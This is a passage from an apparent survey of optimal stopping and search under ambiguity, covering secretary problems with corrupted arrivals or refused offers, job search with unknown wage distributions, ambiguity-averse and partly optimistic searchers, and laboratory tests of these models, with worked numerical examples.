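Neither employer uses what she could learn about c. Among the first 384 of 1,000 applicants, she should expect about four records if c is 0.6 and about ten if it is 1.67, so the count is evidence about c. A Bayesian with a prior over c would use it to adjust her cutoff. Other models can combine learning with rectangularity, but more ambiguity does not always make people want to learn more. In the model of *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), it can be best to act at once without learning.

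Robert Strotz proposed in 1955 that people who foresee abandoning their plans should choose the best action now, taking the behaviour of their later selves as given. This is now a standard approach in economics. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, apply it to stopping problems in which the searcher gives weight α to the lowest expected payoff over her set of priors and weight 1 − α to the highest. With α strictly between 0 and 1, she may abandon her plan even if the set is rectangular, so Huang and Yu look for an equilibrium, a rule that no later self wants to depart from. Their method does not require rectangularity. In their main application, the option to carry out a project whose value fluctuates by an unknown amount, a searcher who gives more weight to the worst case stops sooner.

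Another possibility is to judge plans only from the starting point and assume that the searcher can commit to one. Backward induction then fails on the original problem, but *Optimal stopping under model uncertainty* provides a solution for a family of criteria that includes average value at risk, a measure of loss used in finance. It reduces the problem to a collection of ordinary stopping problems that differ in a single number, each of which can be solved by backward induction.

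*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that there is no generally accepted solution for a searcher who can neither commit to a plan nor trust her later selves to agree with her. The definition it proposes covers preferences of any form, but gives a unique answer only once one has specified what the searcher does when stopping now and the best later stop are equally good.

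## Secretary rules for corrupted arrivals and refused offers

In Chudjakow and Riedel's model, the employer suspects that the probability she assigns to each applicant being a record is slightly wrong. She might instead believe that most offers arrive at random, but that somebody has timed a few of them to mislead her. In 2020 Bradac, Gupta, Singla and Zuzic proposed a model of this, the Byzantine secretary problem. An adversary chooses the values of all the offers and the arrival times of some, which are called corrupted. Each of the other offers then arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The searcher sees each offer's value when it arrives, but not whether it is corrupted. A corrupted offer is truly worth the value she sees, and she may accept it.

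The ambiguity here is mainly about the order of the offers, so the cutoff rule has no guarantee. It kept its guarantee in googol because the slips came up in random order, even though the opponent could choose any numbers.

### How one early offer defeats the cutoff rule

Suppose a house seller expects ten bids. Nine are between 200,000 and 300,000 and arrive in random order. An adversary makes the tenth, a bid of 3 million, arrive first. With ten offers, the cutoff rule rejects the first three and accepts the next bid that beats all earlier ones, so she rejects the 3 million and no later bid qualifies. If she has to take the last bid, she gets the best of the nine with probability 1/9. A planted first bid of 301,000 would have the same effect, since it also beats the other nine.

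Argue, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs* that this weakness is common among rules designed for random order. Such rules estimate a threshold from the early offers, and a few well-placed offers can spoil the estimate.

### Why the benchmark is the second-best uncorrupted offer

No rule can guarantee that the searcher does nearly as well as the best uncorrupted offer. Suppose one uncorrupted offer is far better than the others. The adversary draws r random times and places offers of rising value at them, all better than the ordinary offers and worse than the outstanding one. If he chooses the values as carefully as an opponent in googol would, the searcher cannot use them to recognize the outstanding offer. When it arrives, it looks like the next offer in the rising series.

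The outstanding offer is equally likely to come at any of the r + 1 places in the series. Her probabilities of stopping at each member of a rising series add up to at most 1, so she takes the outstanding offer with probability at most 1/(r + 1). With nine planted offers, her chance is at most one in ten, however many ordinary offers there are. If each member of the series is worth a thousand times the one before, she also gets little more than a tenth of the outstanding offer's value on average.

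Bradac and colleagues therefore count her as successful if she accepts any offer, corrupted or not, that is worth at least as much as the second-best uncorrupted offer. In the example this benchmark is low because that offer is ordinary. When two uncorrupted offers are good, there is a 1/4 probability that the second-best arrives in the first half and the best in the second half. She can then use the early one to set her threshold before the late one arrives.

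### Estimating the benchmark

The searcher still has to choose which early offer to use as the threshold. When the goal is a high expected value, Bradac and colleagues use layers of estimates, each more precise than the last.

Suppose she knows the benchmark only to within a factor of 1,000. That range contains ten levels, each twice as high as the one below. She picks a level at random and takes the first offer in the next stretch of time that reaches it. If the stretch contains an offer worth at least ten times the benchmark, she has a 1/10 chance of having picked the highest level it reaches, in which case she gets at least half its value. Her expected value is therefore at least half the benchmark. If the best offer in the stretch is instead worth at least the benchmark but less than ten times it, her uncertainty falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, and she needs only four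 levels in the following stretch.

Each layer thus either yields a good share of the benchmark or reduces the error to roughly its logarithm. The number of layers is about log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. With logarithms to base 2, this is 4 for every n from 17 to 65,536. She can accept only one offer and does not know which layer will yield a good share, so she has to choose a layer at random. Bradac and colleagues guaranteed a share of the benchmark of order 1/(log* n)², and Argue and colleagues raised it to order 1/log* n.

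A searcher who wants to maximise her probability of reaching the benchmark has a lower guarantee. Bradac and colleagues showed that some randomised rule succeeds with probability of order 1/(log n)², but their proof used the minimax theorem and did not construct the rule. Argue and colleagues gave an explicit rule that succeeds with probability of order 1/log n.

Their rule combines a binary search with about log n copies of the cutoff rule, each with a different observation period. To defeat all the copies, the adversary has to plant a high offer in every period, and these offers must get lower over time. The binary search exploits this pattern. It takes every offer from the first quarter of the time as a candidate threshold, then tries the median remaining candidate in each later period and discards about half of the candidates.

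For example, let the candidates be 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, with 50 the true benchmark.

| Period | Threshold | Highest offer | First offer above threshold | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90 | 45 | 50, 60, 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | none | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 55 | none |

When no candidates are left, one of the offers found, here the 55, must have been at least as good as the benchmark. The searcher cannot accept both the 45 and the 55, so she decides at random beforehand which period's find to accept, which is why the guarantee shrinks with log n. The guarantee also depends on the second-best uncorrupted offer having arrived in the first quarter.

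### Choosing many offers

The guarantees are much better if she can accept a large number K of offers. If K is at least some power of (log n)/ε, Bradac and colleagues obtain a share 1 − ε of the value of the best selection of uncorrupted offers, leaving out the largest one. The guarantee does not depend on how many offers are corrupted.

Later work extends this to requests that use several limited resources at once, such as staff time and floor space. Argue and colleagues guaranteed a constant share of the benchmark. Ghuge, Singla and Wang (2025), in *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation*, raise the share to 1 − ε if there are at least about 1/ε² units of every resource, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their rule puts a price on each resource,

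price = opening price × exp(δ × (amount used so far − amount planned so far)),

and accepts a request if it is worth more than the resources it needs. The opening price requires only a rough estimate of the total value available. After that, the price responds to how much she has used and not to how high the offers were. Accepting a bid of 3 million for one unit raises the price by the same percentage as accepting any other bid for one unit. If corrupted requests use up a resource too quickly, its price climbs so steeply that they would have to bring in more than the whole benchmark before it ran out.

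### What a Bayesian would have to believe about the order

A Bayesian facing corrupted offers needs a prior over their number, values and arrival times, including how the times depend on the values. The guarantees require only that the uncorrupted offers arrive independently at random.

A searcher with a narrower suspicion can do much better than 1/log n. Suppose she suspects only that a planted offer, better than all the rest, may come first. She could pass over the first half of the offers and then take the next one that is among the best two so far. In a long sequence, this rule gets the best uncorrupted offer with probability 0.347 if there is a planted offer and 0.25 if there is not. The cutoff rule's probabilities are 0 and 0.368, respectively. She should prefer the best-two rule to the cutoff rule if she thinks the chance of a planted offer is above about 25%.

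Protecting against more planted offers lowers the chance of finding the best offer when none are planted. If up to nine may come at the start, the same approach passes over about 77% of the offers and then takes the first that ranks among the best ten so far. If none are planted, this rule finds the best offer with probability only 0.077.

Some knowledge of timing can also help. In *The Secretary Problem with a Stochastic Precursor* (2026), the searcher receives a signal at some point before the best offer arrives. When offers arrive in random order, a simple threshold rule that uses the signal succeeds with probability above 1/e, and this guarantee still holds if the searcher underestimates the signal's quality. The signal helps less when an adversary chooses the order, though randomising and remembering past signals still improve the result. The proofs require that the signal always precedes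 the best offer. The evidence that a fallback rule limits the damage from missing signals and false alarms is only experimental.

### Offers that may be refused

Even if an employer trusts that candidates arrive in random order, the one she chooses may refuse. Perez-Salazar, Singh and Toriello (2024), in *Robust Online Selection with Uncertain Offer Acceptance*, assume that each candidate accepts with the same known probability p, independently of the others and of his rank. After a refusal, the employer continues searching but cannot return to earlier candidates. Because p is known, the refusals are ordinary risk. The ambiguity is about the employer's preferences, since the rule has to work whatever value she places on the second-best candidate, the third-best and so on.

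In 1975 M. H. Smith solved the problem for an employer who values only the best candidate. She passes over a share x and then makes an offer to every record until one accepts. Records appear at a rate of 1/t and each accepts with probability p, so the search is still open at time t with probability (x/t)^p. In a long sequence, she hires the best candidate with probability

∫ p × (x/t)^p dt = p(x^p − x)/(1 − p),

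where the integral runs from x to 1. This is greatest at x = p^(1/(1 − p)), where the probability of success is also x. For p = 0.6, she passes over 28% of the candidates and hires the best with probability 0.28. As p approaches 1, both numbers approach 1/e.

When most candidates refuse, an employer who follows this rule often hires nobody. With p = 0.2, the employer fills the post only 33% of the time, because the rule allows offers only to candidates who are better than all earlier ones. That is a poor result for an employer who would have been happy with the fifth-best candidate.

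The robust ratio covers every such preference. It is the smallest value, over all k from 1 to n, of

P(she hires one of the k best) / (1 − (1 − p)^k).

The denominator is the probability that at least one of the k best candidates would accept. Perez-Salazar and colleagues prove that a rule with robust ratio γ gives the employer at least γ times the expected value of the best candidate who would accept, for any values she assigns to the ranks, as long as a better rank is never worth less. The benchmark is therefore the choice an employer would make after seeing every candidate and knowing who would accept.

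The proof splits the values into steps. If the three best candidates are worth 10, 6 and 1 and the others nothing, a hire earns 4 for being the best, 5 for being among the best two and 1 for being among the best three. The rule obtains at least a share γ of each part, and so at least a share γ of the total.

### The linear programme

To find the rule with the highest ratio, Perez-Salazar and colleagues use a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let x(t, s) be the probability that the search reaches candidate t, that he is the s-th best so far and that he gets an offer. The search reaches him unless somebody has already accepted, and his rank so far is equally likely to be anything from 1 to t. Therefore

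x(t, s) ≤ (1/t) × (1 − p × the sum of x over all earlier candidates).

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these constraints describe a rule. When candidate t is the s-th best so far, the employer makes him an offer with probability x(t, s) divided by the right-hand side. Her probability of hiring one of the k best is also linear in these numbers, so the programme can maximise γ subject to one constraint for each k.

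If p is at least about 0.594, Smith's rule is best for a long sequence, with a robust ratio of p^(p/(1 − p)), or 0.465 for p = 0.6. For lower p, a rule can still guarantee a ratio of 0.466 if it sometimes makes offers to candidates who are not records. With p = 0.2, one such rule passes over the first 28% of candidates, then makes an offer to every record, two thirds of those who are second-best so far, 44% of those who are third-best, and so on. It fills the post with probability 0.53, compared with 0.33 under Smith's rule, but hires the best candidate with probability 0.093 instead of 0.134.

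As p approaches 0, the guarantee rises to at least 0.51. Perez-Salazar and colleagues conjecture from numerical solutions that the true limit is 0.745, which no rule can exceed for any p. They also tested the robust rule on 200 candidates against Mitsushi Tamaki's 1991 rule, which maximises the chance of hiring the best candidate among those who would accept. The robust rule generally earned more when p was below about 0.2. That range includes their main application, online advertising, where fewer than 1% of viewers typically click.

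### Preferences and acceptance rates

A Bayesian employer in this model needs no prior over environments, because she knows both p and that the order is random. She does have to specify what each rank is worth to her, which the robust ratio makes unnecessary. The dual of the linear programme assigns weights to the values of k, choosing those that make the best achievable performance as low as possible. These weights act as a least favourable prior over preferences, and the robust rule is optimal for an employer whose preferences have these weights. When p is above 0.594 and the sequence is long, all the weight is on k = 1, so the least favourable preferences are those of Smith's employer, who wants only the best candidate.

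For other employers, the guarantee can mean a much worse result. If any candidate will do, the employer should make an offer to everyone from the start, which almost certainly fills the post in a long sequence. With p = 0.2, the robust rule described above leaves the post empty 47% of the time.

The model excludes ambiguity about acceptance, so it treats p as known. For an employer who wants only the best candidate, uncertainty about p matters little over a moderate range. If she ignores refusals and passes over the first 37% of candidates when p is 0.6, she hires the best with probability 0.271 instead of 0.279. A more serious problem is that the probability of acceptance may fall with quality, since the best candidates often have other offers. The robust ratio's guarantee does not cover that case because it requires every candidate to be equally likely to accept.

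## A job seeker who does not know the wage distribution

A job seeker earns the wage she accepts, whatever its rank among her offers, so she faces a search problem rather than a secretary problem. *Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) set out the standard model, in which the job seeker knows the wage distribution.

An unemployed worker draws one wage offer per period from a distribution F. If she accepts a wage w, she earns it in every period from then on, which is worth w/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. If she refuses, she gets an income c for the period, such as unemployment benefit, and draws again in the next. At her reservation wage w she is indifferent, so

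w/(1 − β) = c + (β/(1 − β)) × (expected value of the larger of w and the next offer).

The expected value on the right is w plus the expected excess, which is the average amount by which an offer exceeds w, counting offers below w as zero. Multiplying through by 1 − β and collecting terms gives

w − c = (β/(1 − β)) × (expected excess of an offer over w).

The left side is what she loses this period by refusing w, and the right side is the present value of the rise in wages she can expect from the next offer. If offers are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected excess is (1 − w)²/2. With c = 0 and β = 0.9, the equation becomes w = 4.5(1 − w)², so w is 0.627. She accepts 37% of offers, so she sees 2.7 offers on average, including the one she accepts. A benefit of 0.3 would raise her reservation wage to 0.701.

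A job seeker who knows the wage distribution is in the same situation after every refusal, so she never wants an offer she has already turned down. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) point out in *Search* that the best rule is therefore the same with or without recall. This no longer holds if she learns about the distribution as she searches.

### When an offer is also news

Suppose a job seeker thinks offers are equally likely to be uniform between 0 and 1 or uniform between 0 and 2. If she knew which, her reservation wage would be 0.627 in the first case and 1.254 in the second. If the first offer is 1.1, she knows that wages go up to 2, so she refuses it. An offer of 0.9 is twice as likely in the first case as in the second, so it raises her probability for the first case to 2/3. Even if she could learn the true distribution immediately after refusing 0.9, refusing would be worth only 2/3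 × 0.627 + 1/3 × 1.254, or 0.836, on average. She therefore accepts 0.9, although she would refuse 1.1.

Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied this problem for a buyer who pays a fixed cost for each price quote and cannot go back to an earlier shop. The buyer knows the possible prices but not their probabilities. She has a prior over these probabilities and updates it with every quote.

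In Rothschild's own example, a shop would lose a buyer by cutting its price from 3 to 2. The possible prices are 1, 2 and 3, and each quote costs 0.01. The buyer considers only two possibilities, that every shop charges 3 or that 99% of shops charge 1 and the rest charge 2. If her first quote is 3, she knows that every shop charges 3, so she buys. If it is 2, she knows that almost all shops charge 1, so she leaves and searches until she finds that price, expecting to pay about 1.01 including the cost of the extra quotes.

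Economists would like to rule this out, because market models are much simpler if lower prices bring in more buyers. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) studies a buyer with two candidate distributions and free recall, and identifies when she needs to look only one quote ahead, comparing the expected fall in her lowest price with the cost of a quote. For any given belief she then has a price cutoff, which falls as she becomes more confident that prices are low. In Rothschild's example the buyer also has a cutoff after every quote. The difficulty is that the quote itself changes the cutoff, which is 3 after a quote of 3 and just above 1 after a quote of 2.

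The Bayes rule has the usual form, with a reservation price after every history, if the prior is a Dirichlet distribution. A buyer with this prior acts as if she started with some imaginary quotes, and she estimates the probability of each price by its share of all quotes, real and imaginary. Seeing one price therefore does not change the relative likelihoods of the others.

Let the prices again be 1, 2 and 3, with one imaginary quote for each. If the first real quote is 2 instead of 3, the buyer saves 1 by accepting it. The lower quote also reduces the price she expects next, but only by 1/4, because it replaces a 3 with a 2 among four quotes. Rothschild proves that the same comparison holds when she may search many more times, so anyone with a Dirichlet prior who would accept some price would also accept every lower one.

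This buyer also becomes discouraged. After n quotes of 3 in a row, one more quote saves her 3/(3 + n) on average. If a quote costs 0.28, she keeps searching after seven such quotes and buys at 3 on the eighth. A buyer who was certain that the three prices were equally common would never buy at 3, or even at 2. A buyer who started with ten imaginary quotes for each price and then saw only 3s would buy on the seventy-eighth quote. Rothschild shows that, after enough searches, his buyers always accept any price.

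*Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning* (Harstad and Postlewaite, 1979) shows that a Dirichlet prior no longer guarantees a reservation price if the buyer also decides how much to buy. In its example, the buyer has 2 left to spend after the first quote, and another quote costs 1. She badly needs two thirds of a unit of the good, and anything beyond that is worth less per unit to her. At a price of 3 she can just afford two thirds of a unit, so she buys, because after a second quote of 3 she could afford only a third. At a price of 1/4 she can afford eight units, and she could still afford four if the second quote were also 1/4, so she searches again in the hope of a price of 1/320. A reservation price is guaranteed again if her utility function is homogeneous, meaning that scaling up everything she consumes multiplies her utility by a fixed power of the scale.

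### The cost of assuming the wrong distribution

A job seeker who is certain of the wage distribution learns nothing about it from the offers she sees. Rothschild became interested in learning partly because Joseph Gastwirth had found that the rule for a known distribution is not robust to errors in that distribution. Gastwirth's paper circulated in 1971 and was published as *On probabilistic models of consumer search for information* (1976).

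The loss depends heavily on whether the job seeker overestimates or underestimates wages. Suppose that wages are uniform between 0 and 1, with c = 0 and β = 0.9, but she is certain that the highest wage is some other number. Her reservation wage is then 0.627 times that number.

| Highest wage she assumes | Reservation wage | Share of the best achievable lifetime income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 90% |
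| 0.75 | 0.470 | 97% |
| 1 (correct) | 0.627 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0.783 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 0.940 | 54% |
| 1.6 | 1.003 | 0% |

She loses a tenth of her lifetime income if she assumes the maximum wage is half its true value. If her assumed maximum is 60% too high, she refuses every offer and stays unemployed forever. A Bayesian who gave the true distribution even a small prior probability would avoid permanent unemployment, because a long run of offers below 1 would lower her reservation wage. But she would need to have thought of the true distribution, or something close to it, in advance. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk add that the Bayesian problem is usually intractable, and that solutions for special cases are fragile because they depend on the searcher's beliefs about what she does not know.

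### An ambiguity-averse job seeker

Nishimura and Ozaki gave a different answer in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001), published in 2004 as *Search and Knightian uncertainty*. Knightian uncertainty is another name for ambiguity. Their job seeker considers a set of possible wage distributions and maximises the lowest expected lifetime income that any of them would give her.

The simplest such set is called ε-contamination. Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2011), in *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty*, define it as all the distributions

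(1 − ε)F + εQ,

where Q may be any distribution on the same range of wages. The job seeker trusts F up to a share ε of the offers, about which she knows nothing beyond the range. The larger ε is, the larger the set and the greater the ambiguity. She allows for a different Q in each period, so past offers teach her nothing about Q and she does not update.

To find her worst case, consider what an offer x is worth to her. She can always refuse it, so it is worth the larger of x and her reservation wage w. The worst Q therefore produces only offers that she would refuse, and these have no excess over w. Her expected excess falls to 1 − ε times its value under F, and her reservation wage solves

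w − c = (β/(1 − β)) × (1 − ε) × (expected excess over w under F).

With F uniform between 0 and 1, c = 0, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the equation is w = 3.6(1 − w)², and the reservation wage is 0.594, down from 0.627 when ε = 0. The table shows the effect for other values of ε. Its last three columns express expected lifetime income as a constant income per period.

| ε | Reservation wage | Income if F is correct | Guaranteed income | Income guaranteed by a reservation wage of 0.627 |
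|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.627 | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| 0.2 | 0.594 | 0.695 | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.686 | 0.577 | 0.566 |
| 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.606 | 0.280 | 0.227 |

At ε = 0.2, the choice between the two reservation wages hardly matters. The ambiguity-averse job seeker loses about 0.2% of her income if F is correct, and a job seeker who ignores the ambiguity loses about 0.2% in the worst case. The choice becomes important only when she has little confidence in F. As ε approaches 1, her reservation wage approaches c, so she takes any job that pays at least as much as being unemployed. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's objection that the maximin payoff criterion rules out all search applies to this extreme case.

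Nishimura and Ozaki prove in a general framework that spreading out a known wage distribution while keeping its mean raises the reservation wage, whereas adding ambiguity lowers it. Suppose the job seeker knows that every offer is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The mean is still 0.5, but the offers are as spread out as they can be. Her expected excess is now (1 − w)/2, which gives w = 4.5(1 − w) and a reservation wage of 0.818. The added risk raises her reservation wage because she gains from the higher offers and can refuse the lower ones.

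The two results are easier to reconcile when the job seeker knows only the mean. Suppose offers can follow any distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5. Many of these distributions, including the one in which every offer is either 0 or 1, would make searching very attractive. Her worst case is that every offer is exactly 0.5, because she then gains nothing by being selective. Her reservation wage is therefore 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. An ambiguity-averse job seeker who knows the mean but not how widely wages vary acts as if every offer will equal the mean.

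Ambiguity also lowers the reservation wage of a risk-averse job seeker. Asano and colleagues note that the effect of a wider spread of wage offers is then unclear, because she dislikes variation in income but can still refuse low offers.

Another way to model distrust of F is to allow any distribution but penalise those far from F. Chan and Yip, in *On the Ambiguity of Job Search*, measure the distance by relative entropy, which grows as the likelihood ratio between the two distributions moves away from 1. If x is the lifetime value of a job and w the lowest value the job seeker accepts, her worst case multiplies the density of x under F by a number proportional to

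exp(−κ × max(x, w)),

where a larger κ means more distrust. The reduction is gradual, with the best jobs losing the most. If job values are uniform between 0 and 1, β is 0.9, there is no benefit and κ is 5, the job seeker's cutoff falls from 0.627 to 0.556. In her worst case, the best jobs are only about a ninth as likely as those she would refuse, though under F they are equally likely.

Chan and Yip put this job seeker into a model of the whole labour market, where her lower demands make hiring more profitable and shorten unemployment. Firms can also be ambiguity averse, which has the opposite effect. In the extreme case, firms post no vacancies because they fear that no match will be productive enough.

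### The Bayesian with the same reservation wage

Nishimura and Ozaki's job seeker with ε = 0.2 behaves exactly like a Bayesian who is sure that 80% of offers come from F and the other 20% are worthless. This is an instance of Riedel's theorem that an ambiguity-averse searcher acts like a Bayesian with a worst-case prior from her set. She also behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the other 20% are any wages up to 0.594, since both searchers refuse all such offers.

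An observer who sees only which wages a person accepts therefore cannot tell an ambiguity-averse job seeker from a pessimistic one. Raising the benefit c does not distinguish them either, because both use the same expected excess in the reservation-wage equation and so raise their reservation wages by the same amount.

Suppose the job seeker is instead an employer who meets workers one at a time. The wages they ask for come from the same distribution, and she earns 1 minus the wage in every period after she hires one. If she has no doubts about F, she pays up to 0.373. An ambiguity-averse employer fears that workers will ask for too much, so she accepts less profit and pays up to 0.406. A Bayesian employer who believes that a fifth of workers will ask for nothing pays no more than 0.266.

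But a Bayesian could instead believe that the extra fifth of wages are all exactly 0.5. She would then refuse them both as a worker and as an employer. Her reservation wage would be 0.594 as a worker and 0.406 as an employer, the same as the ambiguity-averse person's.

Bets on the wage distinguish the ambiguity-averse person from every Bayesian. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if another worker's next offer is above 0.5, and a second pays 1 if it is not. A Bayesian who cares only about expected payoff would pay prices for the two tickets that add up to 1, such as 0.40 for the first and 0.60 for the second if she believes that a fifth of offers are worthless. The ambiguity-averse person values each ticket separately at its worst case, 0.8 × 0.5, so she would pay at most 0.40 for either. This version of a choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows that her worst-case belief changes with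 what she stands to gain.

An ambiguity-averse job seeker may also differ from many Bayesians in not learning from the offers she sees, though a Bayesian who is sure of a distribution doesn't learn from them either. The Bayesian who was unsure whether wages went up to 1 or to 2 refused an offer of 1.1, because it showed that wages went up to 2 and that a better offer was worth waiting for. If the ambiguity-averse job seeker fears in every period that the next offer will come from the lower range, whatever she has seen, her reservation wage stays at 0.627 and she accepts 1.1. If wages do go up to 2, this reservation wage gives her about 90% of the best achievable lifetime income.

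### Laboratory tests

Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2015), in *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity*, tested whether people search less when they do not know the distribution. Their subjects were 44 students at Osaka University. In each game, a computer made a subject up to 20 offers of points, one per round, without recall or discounting. A subject who refused all 20 got no points. At the end, each subject received one yen per point from one randomly chosen game, plus 1,000 yen for taking part.

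In some games, the subjects knew that the points were uniform between 1 and 3,000. In others, they knew only the range, and the experimenters told them that the computer might pick a different distribution in every round. This was meant to stop them from learning, so that the test would match Nishimura and Ozaki's model. The computer in fact always used the uniform distribution, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what the subjects knew.

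The 2014 version of *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity* reports that when subjects simply accepted or refused each offer, they searched for 6.81 rounds on average if they knew the distribution and 5.63 if they did not. The share of subjects still searching showed no clear difference between the two conditions in the first two rounds. The gap was widest in the seventh, when the share was 11.4 percentage points lower if subjects did not know the distribution. After allowing for differences between subjects and for the points each had won in the previous game, Asano and colleagues estimated that not knowing the distribution shortened the search by 0.83 rounds (p = 0.06).

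Subjects may have stopped sooner because they happened to get better offers, rather than because they asked for less. People who ask for little also leave early, so those still searching in later rounds have higher reservation values than the group as a whole. Asano and colleagues therefore had each subject play two more games, one of each kind. Before each game, the subject wrote down the lowest number they would accept in each of the 20 rounds, and the computer then followed these instructions.

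Across all 44 subjects, ambiguity had no detectable effect on these reservation values. The estimated effect was an increase of 1 point or a decrease of 10, depending on the controls, with standard errors of about 20. An effect appeared only when Asano and colleagues kept only the lists that agreed with every choice the same subject had made in the corresponding accept-or-refuse games. This left 16 of the 44 lists for the known distribution and 20 for the unknown one. In these lists, ambiguity lowered the reservation values by about 54 points on average. In round 18, the mean was 1,848 with the known distribution and 1,532 with the unknown one.

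Keeping only the consistent lists removes subjects who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, but it also over-represents people who stop early, because someone who accepts an offer in the first or second round makes few choices that could contradict her list. In the accept-or-refuse games, the consistent subjects searched for less time than the full group (6.18 rounds against 6.81 when the distribution was known). The two sets of lists also come partly from different people, so the gap of more than 300 points in round 18 is weaker evidence than the average effect, which accounts for differences between subjects.

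The average effect is about as large as the theory predicts for mild ambiguity. With ε = 0.1, a subject who follows Nishimura and Ozaki's model should lower her reservation values by about 55 points on average. The reduction should be 28 points in the first round, when she has many chances left, and 150 points in round 19. Her search should shorten by about half a round, from 8.1 to 7.6 rounds. The subjects stopped earlier than that even when they knew the distribution, which is common in search experiments.

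The 2011 version's formula for the 20-round game implies a much larger effect. It multiplies the whole value of a round by 1 − ε, as if a bad draw ended the search with nothing. But a subject can refuse a bad draw and keep the value of the remaining rounds. With ε = 0.1, the formula lowers the first reservation value from about 2,750 to 1,880, while the correct calculation lowers it to 2,720. Using the formula would make the subjects seem almost indifferent to ambiguity.

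That version also reports that risk-averse subjects reacted to the unknown distribution by setting lower reservation values and stopping earlier, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking subjects did not react significantly. The theory does not predict this difference. It treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as separate and predicts shorter searches for all subjects.

The experiment cannot show that the subjects who asked for less were ambiguity averse. A Bayesian who suspected that an undisclosed distribution was poor would also have asked for less. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed to offer bets on the next number, like the two tickets, in addition to the search.

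### Job seekers who are partly optimistic

In Nishimura and Ozaki's model, ambiguity always makes the job seeker pessimistic, and the size of her set of distributions represents both how little she knows and how much she dislikes not knowing. *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited* (Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki, 2023) separates the two. Its job seeker still trusts F for a share 1 − ε of offers. For the rest, she gives weight α to the best possible case and 1 − α to the worst. Setting α = 0 gives the earlier model.

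With offers uniform between 0 and 1, the best case is an offer of 1, which has an excess of 1 − w. The reservation wage solves

w − c = (β/(1 − β)) × ((1 − ε)(1 − w)²/2 + εα(1 − w)).

More ambiguity thus replaces some ordinary offers, which have an expected excess of (1 − w)²/2, with doubtful ones, which have an excess of α(1 − w). This raises the reservation wage if α is more than (1 − w)/2 and lowers it if α is less. With c = 0 and β = 0.9, the dividing value of α is 0.187. At ε = 0.2, the reservation wage is 0.612 for α = 0.1 and 0.645 for α = 0.3, compared with 0.627 without ambiguity.

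The dividing line depends on how patient she is.

| β | Reservation wage without ambiguity | Optimism above which ambiguity raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.366 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.187 |
| 0.99 | 0.868 | 0.066 |

A patient job seeker holds out for a wage near the top of the range. Few ordinary offers exceed it, and then only slightly, so even a small weight on the best case can outweigh them. Kishishita and colleagues prove that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, more ambiguity lengthens the search if β is close enough to 1. They assume that the job seeker evaluates each period by the same formula and works backwards. This avoids the changes of plan that Huang and Yu treat as a game between a searcher's present and later selves.

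A Bayesian would search the same way as this job seeker if she believed that a share εα of offers were at the top of the range and a share ε(1 − α) were too low to accept. A job seeker who searches longer may therefore be optimistic about what she doesn't know, or may simply expect higher wages.

In a game with a fixed number of rounds, partial optimism can raise the reservation values at the start and lower them towards the end. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a subject in the Osaka experiment should set a higher reservation value in the first four rounds than she would without ambiguity, and a lower one in rounds 5 to 19. But her first reservation value would rise by only about 4 points out of 3,000, far too little to detect with 44 subjects.

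## Search with a guaranteed share of the best achievable payoff

Nishimura and Ozaki's job seeker keeps searching because she trusts a known wage distribution for most of her offers. By contrast, the searcher in Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's model knows only the range of possible offers, which starts at 0 and may have no upper limit. She begins with an outside option worth x0 > 0. In each round she either stops or draws another offer independently from the same unknown distribution. She has recall, so when she stops she takes the best of x0 and everything she has drawn. Each round multiplies payoffs by a discount factor δ, so stopping after t draws with a best offer of y is worth δ^t × y.

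The maximin payoff criterion rules out searching. One possible environment produces only worthless offers, and a searcher who stops after t draws in that environment gets δ^t × x0. Any rule that involves searching therefore yields less than x0 there, while taking x0 immediately yields x0 in every environment.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk instead use the worst-case ratio of the searcher's payoff to that of the best rule for the true environment. If the searcher has an offer y in hand and the reservation value is c, the best rule is worth the larger of y and c. They require the searcher's rule to earn a given share of this benchmark in every environment and after every history of offers that the environment could have produced. A rule that earns this share at the outset therefore still fails if it earns less after some later history.

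### A quarter of the best payoff in any environment

A very simple rule already guarantees a quarter. In each round, the searcher stops with the same probability q, whatever she has seen. If she holds an offer and nothing better comes, she keeps on average a share

k = q + δ(1 − q)q + δ²(1 − q)²q + … = q/(1 − δ(1 − q))

of its value, and loses the rest to delay. Setting q = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) makes k exactly 1/2. With δ = 0.9, for example, she stops with probability 1/11 in each round and draws ten offers on average.

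If the offer in hand is worth at least c, the best rule stops, and she gets at least half as much as it does. If the offer is worth less than c, the best rule waits for the first offer of at least c. Suppose each draw produces such an offer with probability σ and these offers are worth m on average. The best rule then earns δσm/(1 − δ + δσ).

The searcher may stop before such an offer arrives. For her, each round of waiting multiplies the value of a future offer by δ(1 − q) instead of δ, because she also has to survive her own coin toss. Once the offer has arrived, she goes on tossing and keeps only half its value on average. Her payoff, as a share of the best rule's, is therefore at least

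(1/2) × (1 − δ + δσ)/(2(1 − δ) + δσ).

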